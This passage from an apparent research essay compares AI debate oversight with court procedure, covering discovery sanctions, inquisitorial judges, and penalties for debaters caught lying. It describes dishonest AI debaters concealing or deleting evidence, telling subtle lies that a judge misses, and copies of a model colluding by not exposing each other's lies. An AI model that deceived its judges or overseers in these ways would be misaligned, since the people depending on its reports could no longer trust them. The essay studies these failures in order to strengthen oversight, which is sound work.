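If ρ is 4 and d is 5, the chance of catching a lie in one run is 1/1,024. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the parties would need to run the debate about 3,070 times, with the judge deciding one final claim each time. That is still far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion final claims in the full argument if every claim divides into 99 sub-claims. If ρ were 50 instead of 4, the chance per run would fall to about one in 312 million.

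Li and colleagues also prove that no cleverer set of rules can do much better in this setting. Suppose the judge has an honest Bob to help him, can see the entire argument, and decides in advance or as he goes along which final claims to examine. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, and he wants to be wrong with a probability of no more than ε, he must examine at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

final claims. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 5%, that is 922. The reason is that, however the judge spreads his attention, some set of final claims would change the conclusion and is unlikely to include any that he examines. If those claims were false, he would probably never notice.

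The proof assumes that each final claim is a separate question and that human judgment is a *black box*, so the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask. Some well-known results in complexity theory go further by using the details of how a computation works. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this with human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

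The limit on sensitivity must be combined with a limit on the number of rounds. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 splits a range into two parts, both of which must be free of factors. This split has a sensitivity of only 2, so it would pass a limit of 4 in every round. But in five rounds, with at most four parts each time, she can divide the range into at most 1,024 pieces. Each piece would still be far too large for the judge to search, so she could not finish the argument.

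An honest proof of 1,024 steps would fit within the same limits, but the judge would gain nothing from the debate, because making 3,070 random checks is more work than reading every step. A judge can check even an enormous argument with little work if its sensitivity is low, but checking an argument in which every step matters takes at least as much work as reading it.

The numbers also depend on the judge deciding the final claims correctly. If he were unpredictably wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would lose about 31 of the 3,070 runs, and a dishonest one would expect to lose only about three more. Those three would be very hard to distinguish from losses caused by the judge's mistakes, so a shallow debate with a low ρ is much more practical than this example.

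### True claims that fail

A rule against delicate arguments rejects some true claims. If 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, Alice is right but still loses unless she finds a more robust argument for the same conclusion. A long mathematical proof has the same problem, because one wrong step can invalidate it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and use debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. They expect arguments in law and empirical science to be stable because their conclusions usually draw on many pieces of evidence. Alice can often make an argument more stable by adding independent evidence. But 66 papers that use the same faulty data are closer to one piece of evidence than to 66, and the judge may not know that they share data when he agrees to let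 a majority decide.

Courts also reject true claims for lack of proof. If the worker can't prove on the balance of probabilities that the warehouse company was careless, the court dismisses her claim, even if the company did skip the inspections. The judgment doesn't establish that the inspections took place. Likewise, if Alice loses under Li and colleagues' rule, it means only that she hasn't supported her answer in the required way. A designer who recorded every loss as proof of the opposite answer would train a model on some false answers.

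The court's test is more forgiving in that a judge can find for the worker if her account is somewhat more likely than not, even if one more piece of evidence would have reversed the finding. Under Li and colleagues' rule, a conclusion that easily reversed is suspect. The stricter rule makes more sense for a debater that can search through thousands of possible arguments for one that barely works than for a worker who has only the evidence of her own accident.

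It also matters which side has the burden of proof, because one example can prove that a program has a fault, while proving that it has none requires showing that every part works. If Alice argues part by part that the program has no fault, doubt about any one part can undermine her whole argument, so a rule that rejects unproved claims will tend to reject safe software. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have Alice supply many overlapping tests, so that her argument survives doubt about any one of them. Such tests would give much stronger support to the claim that the program usually works than to the claim that it never fails.

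Rejecting a safe program may be acceptable if it helps people avoid installing a dangerous one. Such mistakes matter more if debate is supposed to tell people everything a system knows, as Barnes and Christiano hoped. They believe that many important decisions can't rest on arguments small or robust enough to check in this way, and nobody has measured how many can.

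## The case for a judge who investigates

In a German court, the judge hearing the lawsuit over the crushed hand would question the chief mechanic. The judge would also choose which witnesses to hear and in what order, and could stop once a witness had settled the matter. The lawyers would suggest questions and watch for mistakes. This is called *inquisitorial procedure*. In *adversarial procedure*, the parties find and present the evidence, and a mostly passive judge or jury decides between them.

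Discovery, disclosure duties and adverse inferences are all ways to get evidence from someone who wants to win. Courts need deadlines, privilege claims and penalties for evasive answers because they leave the search for evidence to the people with the strongest reasons to hide some of it. Critics of adversarial trials therefore see these rules as second best and would give the search to someone with no stake in the outcome. If they are right, a debate designer who copies discovery is adding rules to manage a problem that a different design could avoid.

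### How German civil courts gather evidence

John Langbein made the best-known version of this argument in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). He called American litigation a "lawyer-dominated system" and the German judge the "examiner-in-chief". Timmerbeil quotes both phrases in an article on expert witnesses in Germany and the United States.

In America, long preparation leads up to one continuous trial, so a surprise at trial can be ruinous. A German court holds as many hearings as it needs. Langbein compared this to a theatre that doesn't distinguish between the dress rehearsal and opening night, where nobody has much reason for stage fright. If a witness mentions an unexpected document at one hearing, the other side can answer it at the next.

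German judges also try to avoid collecting evidence that won't matter. According to Willkie's *Introduction to German Civil Procedure* (2023), courts decide most commercial disputes on the written pleadings alone and take evidence that a party offers only if they think it is decisive. The Library of Congress explains that German law has no rules on hearsay or cross-examination because there is no jury to protect from misleading evidence, so judges weigh evidence freely.

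This freedom depends on the judge's skill. The judge in AI debate knows less than the debaters, and so is more like a juror than a German judge. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) point out that scholars have not seriously questioned the supposed superior expertise of judges in inquisitorial systems.

An active judge doesn't automatically get the maintenance log either. Germany has no American-style pretrial discovery, and each party normally supplies the documents it relies on. A court can order the company to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to, but the worker must know enough about the log to refer to it. The judge still needs the power to compel disclosure and some idea of where to use it. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) argue that the usual contrast between the systems is overstated, and that the real differences lie in narrower matters, such as the methods of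 discovery and how involved the judge is in the case.

### Ambush, unequal resources and coached witnesses

In *Adversarial Inquisitions*, Findley (2012) bases his case against adversarial procedure on American criminal trials. These trials rely on two evenly matched opponents to expose each other's falsehoods, but the police control the crime scene and almost all the forensic laboratories, while many defendants depend on underfunded lawyers. Findley cites a 1987 study in New York which found that court-appointed lawyers had investigated only 27% of homicide cases and fewer than 8% of misdemeanours.

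American criminal cases also lack the broad discovery of civil cases. Beyond what *Brady* and a few other rules require, each side can keep much of its evidence secret and surprise the other side with it at trial.

Lawyers may also rehearse testimony with their own witnesses in private. According to research that Findley cites, rehearsal makes witnesses more persuasive even when they are lying. In one experiment, warning witnesses to expect a hostile cross-examination made them more confident, especially if they were mistaken.

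Coaching may be an even bigger problem in AI debate, because training is a form of rehearsal. A debater that has played thousands of games before similar judges has had a lot of practice sounding convincing. Cross-examining a copy of Alice stops her from adjusting her story after she sees Bob's attack, but it can't undo what she learned in training.

Findley counts at least 278 people who were convicted of serious crimes in American courts and later cleared by DNA tests. This shows that adversarial trials can fail badly, but it doesn't show that inquisitorial courts make fewer mistakes. Findley doubts that telling prosecutors to be neutral would change much, and he cites Swiss cases in which supposedly impartial prosecutors failed to investigate impartially. An investigator with nothing to gain can still settle on a theory too early and notice only what supports it. But *Anti-Inquisitorialism*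 expresses some doubt about the American argument that inquisitorial systems are worse at uncovering the truth.

Findley proposes a mixture of the two systems. Lawyers in a public office would alternate between prosecuting and defending, and the two lawyers in a case would jointly guide a single investigation before arguing about what it found. AI debate already has something like this alternation when one model learns to argue both sides. A joint investigation would mean that both debaters propose searches and tests for one shared set, so Bob could request a test that Alice would avoid.

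### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

The main economic argument for advocates, from Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999), is that it can be cheaper to motivate two partisans, each looking for one side's evidence, than one neutral investigator looking for both.

Suppose there may be evidence for the worker and evidence for the company. Searching for either takes effort worth 1 and succeeds with probability x, independently of the other search. If only one search succeeds, the court decides for that side. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the court leaves things as they are, as it does if neither succeeds. The employer sees only the court's decision and can't fine anyone.

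A neutral investigator can't earn a fee for leaving things as they are, because he could collect it without doing anything. He must therefore earn a fee w only when the court decides for one side. He does both searches only if this pays at least as well as doing one:

2x(1 − x)w − 2 ≥ xw − 1

so the fee must be at least

w = 1/[x(1 − 2x)]

The expected cost of this fee is 2(1 − x)/(1 − 2x), which is more than the 2 units of effort the searches require. The investigator needs the extra money because his second search might succeed and cancel out his first. If he found both pieces of evidence, he would also be tempted to hide one.

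An advocate for the worker earns her fee only if the court decides for the worker. She wins with probability x(1 − x) if she searches and has no chance if she doesn't, so a fee of 1/[x(1 − x)] is just enough to make searching worthwhile. The company's advocate needs the same fee, and the fees paid to the two advocates total 2 on average.

| Chance x that a search succeeds | Expected pay of one neutral investigator | Expected pay of two advocates |
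|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | No fee is high enough | 2 |

The same problem could arise with an AI investigator rewarded for reaching a firm conclusion, because it would have a reason to stop after finding evidence for one answer. A designer with access to tool logs could instead reward the evidence itself, which the employer in this example can't do. But *Partisan Advocates* considers contracts that depend on both the information provided and the decision, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

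Other models favour advocates because of the information they hold. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) weighs the parties' better information against the investigator's neutrality. In its model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages a sample. It finds that neither system is always better.

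How much evidence advocates find can also depend on their money. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, calculate that a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial procedure. But the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all the spending, while under the adversarial procedure each party's wealth limits what it can investigate. A debate designer can avoid this problem by giving both debaters the same budget.

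Relying on advocates is less attractive when the judge makes mistakes. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, model two parties who have the same evidence and each propose an interpretation of it. If the court can always tell which interpretation is more likely, both parties propose the most likely one, and the court does as well as an ideal investigator would.

Now suppose the company proposes damages of $100,000, the figure the evidence best supports, and the worker asks for $160,000, which the evidence supports half as well. A perfect court awards $100,000. A court that chooses each figure with a probability proportional to its support will choose hers a third of the time, so she receives $120,000 on average and gains by exaggerating. Froeb and colleagues find that when both parties exaggerate, the result favours the one with the less likely and more extreme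 interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing interpretations or as the evidence grows. But AI debate is meant for judges who find such comparisons hard.

### When only one side knows the damaging fact

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2000) tested the two procedures in the laboratory. Participants tried to uncover a hidden fact that would damage one party's case. The parties led the questioning in the adversarial version, and the judge led it in the inquisitorial version. The experimenters also varied whether only the party the fact would damage knew about it or the opponent knew something about it too.

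The inquisitorial procedure was better at bringing out the fact when only one party knew it, and the adversarial procedure was better when the opponent also had some knowledge. This fits the lawsuit over the log. If the worker has heard that the mechanics kept one, her lawyer has every reason to press the chief mechanic about it. Otherwise, her lawyer's motivation is of little use, and a judge who asks open questions may do better.

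This is probably the most relevant evidence from the legal literature for choosing between the two approaches in AI debate. It suggests that opponents are most useful when they share information, as two copies of a model with the same documents do. The case for an active judge is stronger when one debater has run tests that the other can't see. But people in a laboratory game are very different from AI debaters. Guerra and colleagues also know of only a few experiments that compare the two systems, and say these left out trial costs, settlements and deterrence.

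In a follow-up, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, Block and Parker (2000) looked at the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. They used the data to test Shin's theory that judges would draw different inferences from a failure to reveal the fact under each procedure. The participants did not reason as the theory assumed. Those who decided under the adversarial procedure were more inclined to split the money equally. In a debate, this would be like a judge staying near 50%. That is cautious, but it lets a party that has hidden the decisive fact keep half of what is at stake.

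### A neutral AI or a human who investigates

Michael and colleagues consider whether an AI system could serve as a neutral magistrate. They discuss several of Findley's criticisms of adversarial trials, and other writers' complaints that advocates rely on tricks and distort facts in how they handle witnesses. Michael and colleagues reply that such a magistrate would have to be trained directly to seek the truth. Researchers don't know how to do that and are studying debate as a way to achieve it.

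This is a strong objection to replacing the debaters with one AI investigator. A designer could train an investigator on questions with known answers, but would then have to trust it on questions whose answers nobody can check. The objection doesn't apply to a human judge, who needs no training reward to want the right answer. Such a judge could ask questions, open the sources and run tests.

The judges in the reading experiment could already ask questions, with mixed results when they faced a single consultant. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning brought out the right evidence in some cases, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder with larger sources and more skilful experts.

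A judge with tools needs to rely less on the debaters' answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that debates about computer programs should let participants run code, that open-ended questions will need links to web pages, and that debaters might eventually propose real experiments for the judge to run. In the dispute over software safety, the judge could rerun some of Alice's 40 tests. If she has quoted one passing test and the judge reruns five of the other 39 at random, he has about a 13% chance of finding the single failure. If Bob has seen her tool log, he can tell the judge to rerun test 23, and the judge can see the failure without trusting either debater.

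So a judge's ability to investigate and an opponent's knowledge of where to look are more useful together than separately. The judge's tools can also make up for some missing disclosure, because he can repeat a software test even if Alice refuses to show her results. He would still need the record of a year of machine inspections or a private conversation with a user, since he can't repeat those.

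The judge's time and attention are also limited. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other's claims. An investigating judge who settles on a theory that early could easily run only the tests that confirm it. If he asks an AI assistant to choose the tests, he needs some reason to believe that the assistant is neutral, and the objection about the magistrate applies again.

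### Two consultants who may change their minds

A judge could also ask the two AI systems to work out why they disagree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method based on human mediation. Two AI consultants answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker model, acting as the judge, then reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

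In the debates used for comparison, the consultants had to keep defending their original answers. Both methods used the same 620 cases, consisting of expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the consultants disagreed and one of them was right. There were two pairs of consultants, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and two weaker judges. The average results were as follows:

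| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Consultants argue separately, without seeing each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's original answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 12.9 percentage points and did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. The average gain was 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude. Choosing between the two proposed answers at random would have worked about as well as debate. Always adopting the first answer of Claude or Kimi would have worked slightly better than either method, but the judges would have needed to know which consultant was stronger.

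The judge also contributes very little. Jiang and colleagues' formula for his accuracy is roughly

P(consultants agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that he picks the right answer when they disagree. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so the second term hardly matters. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. If the consultants agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost never rescued them. For GPT-4o and Claude, the advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges, who did about three points worse with disagreement resolution.

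Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model, but disagreement resolution, the collaborative method, could well be more vulnerable. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 86% of its recorded moves, and in 36% it went from the right answer to the wrong one. A dishonest partner would only have to hold out until GPT-4o gave in, and then nobody would be arguing for the truth, whereas debate at least requires the honest side to keep arguing.

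The experiment also gave both consultants the same question and no private documents, so it doesn't show whether collaboration would bring out evidence that only one of them has. It used the method only to answer questions, and didn't train any models on the results. If training rewarded consultants whenever the judge accepted their agreement, they might learn to agree too easily. Jiang and colleagues left the study of active judges to later work. An active judge might ask GPT-4o why it had abandoned its answer, or check the crux with a tool before accepting that the dispute was over.

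## Who enforces the rules, and what enforcement costs

An active judge can ask a debater why it changed its answer but can't make it answer truthfully. Courts have more leverage because they are independent of both parties and have powers the parties lack. A court can order a search, punish a party that obstructs it, and delay the case until the evidence arrives. Discovery would do little for the worker with the crushed hand if the warehouse company could ignore her requests without penalty. In AI debate, these powers would have to come from the developer, who controls the debaters' reward during training.

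### The penalties in Rule 37

American federal courts punish most discovery failures under Rule 37, which EDRM's *Rule 37* reprints with notes by the committee that revised it in 2015. The penalties start small. If the company doesn't produce its log on request, the worker's lawyer must try to settle the matter with the company before asking the court to order production. If the court agrees, the company, its lawyer or both must normally pay the cost of asking the court, including the fees of the worker's lawyer. If the court refuses, the worker or his lawyer must normally pay the company's cost of opposing the request. A side whose position was substantially justified doesn't have to pay. The rule discourages both baseless refusals and baseless demands.

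A company that disobeys the order faces much harsher penalties. The court may treat the worker's version of the disputed facts as proved, bar the company from contesting them, or pause the case until the company obeys. It may also enter a default judgment, which means the worker wins without a trial. The equivalent penalty for a plaintiff is dismissal of the case. In 2011, the Tenth Circuit upheld a dismissal against a plaintiff that had failed to comply with two production orders and then wrongly certified that it had produced everything.

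Courts can also hold a disobedient party in contempt. In a case about destroyed evidence, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Maryland wrote that a defendant named Pappas could avoid imprisonment for civil contempt by paying his opponent's legal fees and costs for the motion.

Rule 37 has a different penalty for a party that fails to disclose evidence it must disclose without being asked. That party usually can't use the evidence at trial. This penalty doesn't hurt a company that wants to hide its log, but the court may also tell the jury about the failure or impose most of the penalties for disobeying an order.

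Lawyers can be penalised too. A court can make a lawyer pay for advising a client to refuse disclosure, and a lawyer who helps a client hide evidence risks losing his licence. If the warehouse manager suggests shredding the log, his lawyer has a strong personal reason to stop him. A debater has no such adviser, since the same model decides what to argue and what to conceal.

### Lost evidence and intent

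Rule 37(e) applies when electronic evidence, such as the company's log, no longer exists. The court must first find that the company should have preserved the log because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, that it didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and that nobody can restore or replace the log. If the loss harms the worker's case, the court may take measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It might let her present evidence to the jury about the missing log, or exclude a piece of the company's evidence that the log might have contradicted.

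The court may impose the harshest measures only if it finds that the company intended to deprive her of the log's use in the lawsuit. These measures are presuming that the log was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, dismissing the case, and entering a default judgment. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, adds that the same condition applies to milder measures that amount to one of these sanctions.

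The committee based this requirement on what a court can infer from lost evidence. According to the notes that EDRM reprints, a party that destroys evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit probably expected the evidence to hurt it. A careless loss doesn't support that conclusion, because the evidence could have favoured either side. If a careless company is as likely to lose a log with twelve inspections as a log with none, the loss doesn't change the odds that the inspections took place. The rule doesn't stop a court from drawing the traditional inference against a party that still has the evidence at trial and doesn't present it.

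Before the change, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligent loss of evidence could justify an adverse inference. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists five that had allowed one in at least some circumstances. Those courts could still do so for paper records and physical objects, because the new rule covers only electronic information. The warehouse company could therefore face a harsher rule for losing a paper binder than for losing the same log in a database, which is hard to justify.

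Courts sometimes impose severe penalties for reasons of fairness, even when the loss of evidence reveals little about what it would have shown. In a lawsuit against General Motors, the plaintiff destroyed the car at issue, perhaps only through negligence, before the company could test it. The appeals court held that a court might need to dismiss a case even if the plaintiff had not acted in bad faith, if the loss left the defendant unable to defend itself. A debate designer can respond more gently by cancelling a debate in which decisive evidence has disappeared and rewarding neither side.

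*Rule 37(e)* also considers a party that tries to destroy evidence and fails. If a copy of a deleted electronic file survives, the rule doesn't apply because nothing is lost, but the court may still punish the attempt under its other powers. Failed attempts would be common in a debate whose software keeps a permanent log. If Alice deletes a test result, Bob can obtain both the result and the record of the deletion. The deletion may show that she understood what the result meant for her case.

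### How often courts punish, and what discovery costs

Rosenthal, a federal judge, complains in the ruling *Memorandum and Opinion* that disputes over lost evidence distract from the merits, add to the cost of discovery and delay decisions. *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases* (Lee, 2011) examines how common these disputes are, using court records from 19 federal districts for cases filed in 2007 and 2008. Lee left out several groups of cases, including prisoners' cases and those in which people represented themselves.

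| Stage | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| All civil cases in the study | 131,992 |
| A party raised spoliation in a motion | 209 |
| A party asked for sanctions because of it | 153 |
| The court ruled on that request | 95 |
| The court granted it | 27 |

The most common penalty was an adverse-inference instruction to the jury, which courts gave in 14 of the 32 cases where they imposed any penalty. Only one case ended in a default judgment on a claim. These cases predate the 2015 rule, so some of the instructions may have punished mere carelessness.

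The low numbers don't show that parties rarely destroy evidence. The worker can't complain about a missing log if she never learns that it existed. Many complaints also never reach a judge. In a survey of lawyers whose cases involved electronic evidence, 7.7% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 5% of defendants' lawyers said somebody had raised spoliation. The threat of punishment may also have prevented some destruction, and the court records can't show that.

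Published rulings are misleading too. Lee found that courts granted 28% of the requests they ruled on, while an earlier study of published rulings on electronic evidence had found 57% for discovery sanctions in general. He thinks the difference is unsurprising because the earlier study relied on published orders. Anyone who learned about discovery from famous cases would probably expect far more punishment than a typical litigant faces.

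Enforcement also takes time. Spoliation first came up an average of 513 days after the case began, about twice the length of the average civil case. Of the spoliation cases, 16.5% went to trial, compared with 0.6% of civil cases generally. Lee describes many of them as "bad blood" cases in which the parties found it extremely hard to settle.

The best figures on the cost of ordinary discovery come from Lee and Willging (2009), in *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*. They asked lawyers about particular federal cases that had ended in late 2008, and about 47% of those they invited replied. The median results were as follows:

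| | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the case to the client | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Share of that cost spent on discovery | 20% | 27% |
| Amount at stake | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| Discovery cost as a share of the stakes | 1.6% | 3.3% |

In the Federal Judicial Center's *FJC Civil Rules Survey*, more than half of the lawyers thought discovery had cost the right amount for what was at stake, and more than 60% thought it had produced the right amount of information. According to the survey's cost chapter, the median share of a typical case's total cost that lawyers thought discovery should take was 33% for plaintiffs' lawyers and 40% for defendants' lawyers, both well above the shares in their own cases.

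Lawyers are much gloomier when asked about litigation in general. In a survey by the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation, 82% agreed that discovery is too expensive. The median estimate was that discovery accounts for 70% of the cost of cases that don't go to trial. The two surveys covered different cases, so they don't directly contradict each other, but people asked about cases in general may well think of the worst ones.

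The costliest 5% of cases in Lee and Willging's survey cost plaintiffs at least $280,000 and defendants at least $300,000. A later analysis of litigation costs, which Lee cites, found that each type of dispute over electronic evidence added about 10% to a party's costs. These figures are old, but the Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019), which repeated many of the survey's questions, received only 91 replies, too few to support any conclusions.

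These results suggest that compelled disclosure can be fairly cheap in ordinary cases because the parties handle most of it without a judge. Most lawyers in the 2009 survey said the parties had reduced the burden of discovery by cooperating. Even so, most of those who mainly represented plaintiffs wanted the rules to enforce discovery duties more effectively, as did most of those who mainly represented defendants and most who represented both.

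### When an AI company holds the evidence

A court's powers are of little use to a party that can't persuade the court to use them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines lawsuits over AI and older automated systems. Companies that held the evidence commonly argued that their opponents hadn't shown a need for it, and that trade secrets, users' privacy or the cost of production should protect it in any case. An opponent may be unable to show why it needs the evidence without first seeing it, a problem Cen and colleagues call the "privatization of proof".

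TrueAllele is a program that calculates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. Cen and colleagues examined 24 criminal proceedings in which its source code was in dispute, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In a California case, *Chubbs*, the court thought published descriptions of the method and existing studies were enough without the source code. In a New Jersey case, *Pickett*, the court ordered access to the code and pointed out that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies meant to show its reliability.

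The defence in *Pickett* had the unusual advantage of being able to point to a hidden flaw in a similar program, FST. FST's source code contained a rule, not mentioned in the published method, that left out some of the genetic data and turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The defence knew about this rule only because another court had already ordered disclosure of FST's code. If every court had required proof of a hidden flaw before ordering disclosure of source code, nobody would have had that proof.

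Even a company that grants access to its data can make that access hard to use. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. OpenAI gave their lawyers two virtual machines for searching the training data. The Times had spent over 150 hours searching when the newspapers' programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. The newspapers then sent OpenAI a list of statements to admit or deny, which OpenAI described as nearly 500 million requests. Under the arrangement that followed, OpenAI searches its data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles, which can miss paraphrases.

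Access to the right files may not be enough for an opponent without the means to use them. Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies usually have and their opponents lack: models, data, internal documentation, records of use, expertise, computing power and software tools. They point out that one can sometimes substitute for another. For example, a party that can't see a model's code may learn as much by running thousands of tests on the model.

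They propose a test in three steps for deciding what a company must provide:

1. The court compares what each side has. It refuses the request if the requesting party can already prove its claim, or if it couldn't prove the claim even with everything the company has.
2. The court divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the company. It does the same for the minimum access needed to reproduce the facts behind the claim. The request must have at least as high a ratio as the minimum.
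3. The company may offer an alternative that is equally useful and no worse in its balance of benefit and risk. It may even offer to accept an adverse inference instead of giving access.

Suppose the minimum is permission to send questions to the model, which is worth $100,000 to the requesting party and poses a $10,000 risk to the company, a value-to-risk ratio of 10. A search of the training data worth $300,000 at a risk of $20,000 has a ratio of 15, so it passes. A complete copy of the model worth $5 million at a risk of $2 million has a ratio of 2.5, so it fails.

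These numbers are hard to find. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the requesting party would have to spend to get equivalent access. This makes a copy of an expensive model look very valuable, even if it would prove no more than a few cheap tests. Their third step could also be open to abuse. A company with a damning file would gladly accept a mild presumption in its place, so the court would have to make the presumption as damaging as the file is likely to be.

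The first step would be useful in AI debate because disclosure wouldn't help a debater that couldn't prove its claim even with everything its opponent has. If the dispute is over an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate, this step would prevent a useless search.

A developer running a debate wouldn't meet most of this resistance, because the debaters own nothing and the developer can read their logs without asking. But if the developer is using the debate to convince a regulator that a new model is safe, it wants one side to win. The regulator would then need direct access to the logs, and the developer might resist with the same arguments about trade secrets and cost.

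### Losing the debate for a lie

Under the original proposal for AI debate by Irving and colleagues, the judge should vote against any debater he catches in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than the truth, an ideal debater under this rule would never lie. The sanction is severe, because a debater with the right answer would lose for one false statement about a minor point.

Michael and colleagues relaxed the rule in their reading experiment because their honest debaters, though skilled, sometimes misread the story, and the judge couldn't always tell whether a debater had lied. They also wanted to see what norms would develop without the rule. They asked judges only to report how likely each answer was to be correct, and didn't tell them to penalise lies heavily.

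Even without the rule, judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, because the honest debater had made a mistake or the dishonest debater had persuaded the judge that the honest one was lying. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, believing it would help. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the opponent had exposed a false statement by the honest debater. Michael and colleagues expect a norm against exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve, presumably because a skilled debater is less likely to say something false by mistake.

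Losing the debate may also be too weak a punishment to deter lying. Suppose Alice has to defend a wrong answer. She wins 60% of the time if she lies undetected, but only 10% of the time if she argues honestly. A win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth 0. If the judge catches her lying with probability q and she then loses, lying earns her 0.6(1 − q) points on average. Honesty earns her 0.1 points on average, so it is the better choice only if q is greater than about 83%.

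The reason is that she would probably have lost anyway. When she is occasionally caught lying, the rule takes away a win she would rarely have got by being honest, so she loses little. A company with a hopeless case has a similar reason to shred its log if the worst that can happen is losing that case. Fines and contempt add a further penalty.

A developer can do the same by subtracting F points from a debater caught lying. If a is the chance of winning with an undetected lie and b is the chance of winning honestly, lying doesn't pay when

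q > (a − b)/(a + F)

If the penalty equals one win (F = 1), the judge needs to catch only 31% of Alice's lies. A penalty of nine wins lowers this to about 5%.

The formula assumes that the judge never mistakes an honest debater for a liar. Suppose instead that the judge makes this mistake 5% of the time, and that an honest debater with the right answer would otherwise win 80% of its debates.

| Extra penalty, in wins | Lies the judge must catch if he makes no false accusations | Lies he must catch if he wrongly accuses 5% of honest debaters | Average score of the honest debater with the right answer |
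|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 84% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 31% | 35% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 11% | 15% | 0.56 |
| 9 | 5% | 10% | 0.31 |

A penalty of nine wins would be a poor substitute for a judge who can recognise lies, because it would take away more than half of the honest debater's average score, and training would push that debater towards statements too vague to be called false. If the judge accuses honest debaters of lying as often as it accuses liars, raising the penalty will never favour honesty.

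The figures also treat all lies as equally easy to catch. A penalty can deter a company that has never suffered it, but a model in training learns from the rewards it receives. If the judge catches clumsy lies but misses subtle ones, training will discourage the clumsy ones and may make the debater better at telling subtle ones.

An extra penalty also makes the game no longer zero-sum. Normally, the two scores add up to 1. When the judge penalizes Alice by 1, she gets −1 and Bob gets 1, for a total of zero. Two copies of a model could then do better on average by never exposing each other's lies. Bob would still gain from exposing Alice in any single debate, so this cooperation would have to develop over many games, but the theory of zero-sum games no longer rules it out.

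The developer could avoid this by giving Bob the points that Alice loses as a penalty. Alice would get −1 and Bob 2, so the scores would again add up to 1. But Bob would then have a reason to accuse Alice of lying whenever he thought the judge might believe him. Rule 37's treatment of legal expenses suggests a remedy, which is to penalize the accuser when an accusation fails and had no reasonable basis.

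### Using copies to tell lies from mistakes

A debate judge who wants to avoid penalizing honest mistakes has to tell deliberate acts from careless ones, as a court must under Rule 37(e). The court has to infer the difference from emails, timing and testimony, while an AI developer can rerun the event to check.

Suppose Alice is defending the claim that some software is safe, and she leaves a failed test out of her summary. The developer can restore her to the moment before she wrote the summary, run 100 copies from there, and give the same test results to another 100 copies that have to argue that the software is unsafe. If 90 of the first group leave out the failure and only 5 of the second group do, the omissions depend on which side they help. If about 30 copies in each group leave it out, carelessness is a better explanation. This makes the committee's reasoning about lost evidence measurable,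 because careless mistakes should help the debater's own side no more often than the other side.

The comparison can't show that an individual copy meant to deceive. Advocates also normally select evidence when they argue, so a difference between the groups proves misconduct only if the rules required Alice to report every test. Still, the comparison would let a developer use the heavy penalty for omissions that serve the debater's case and a light one for random errors, so an honest debater would be less likely to get the heavy penalty for a mistake.

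### Rewarding an admission

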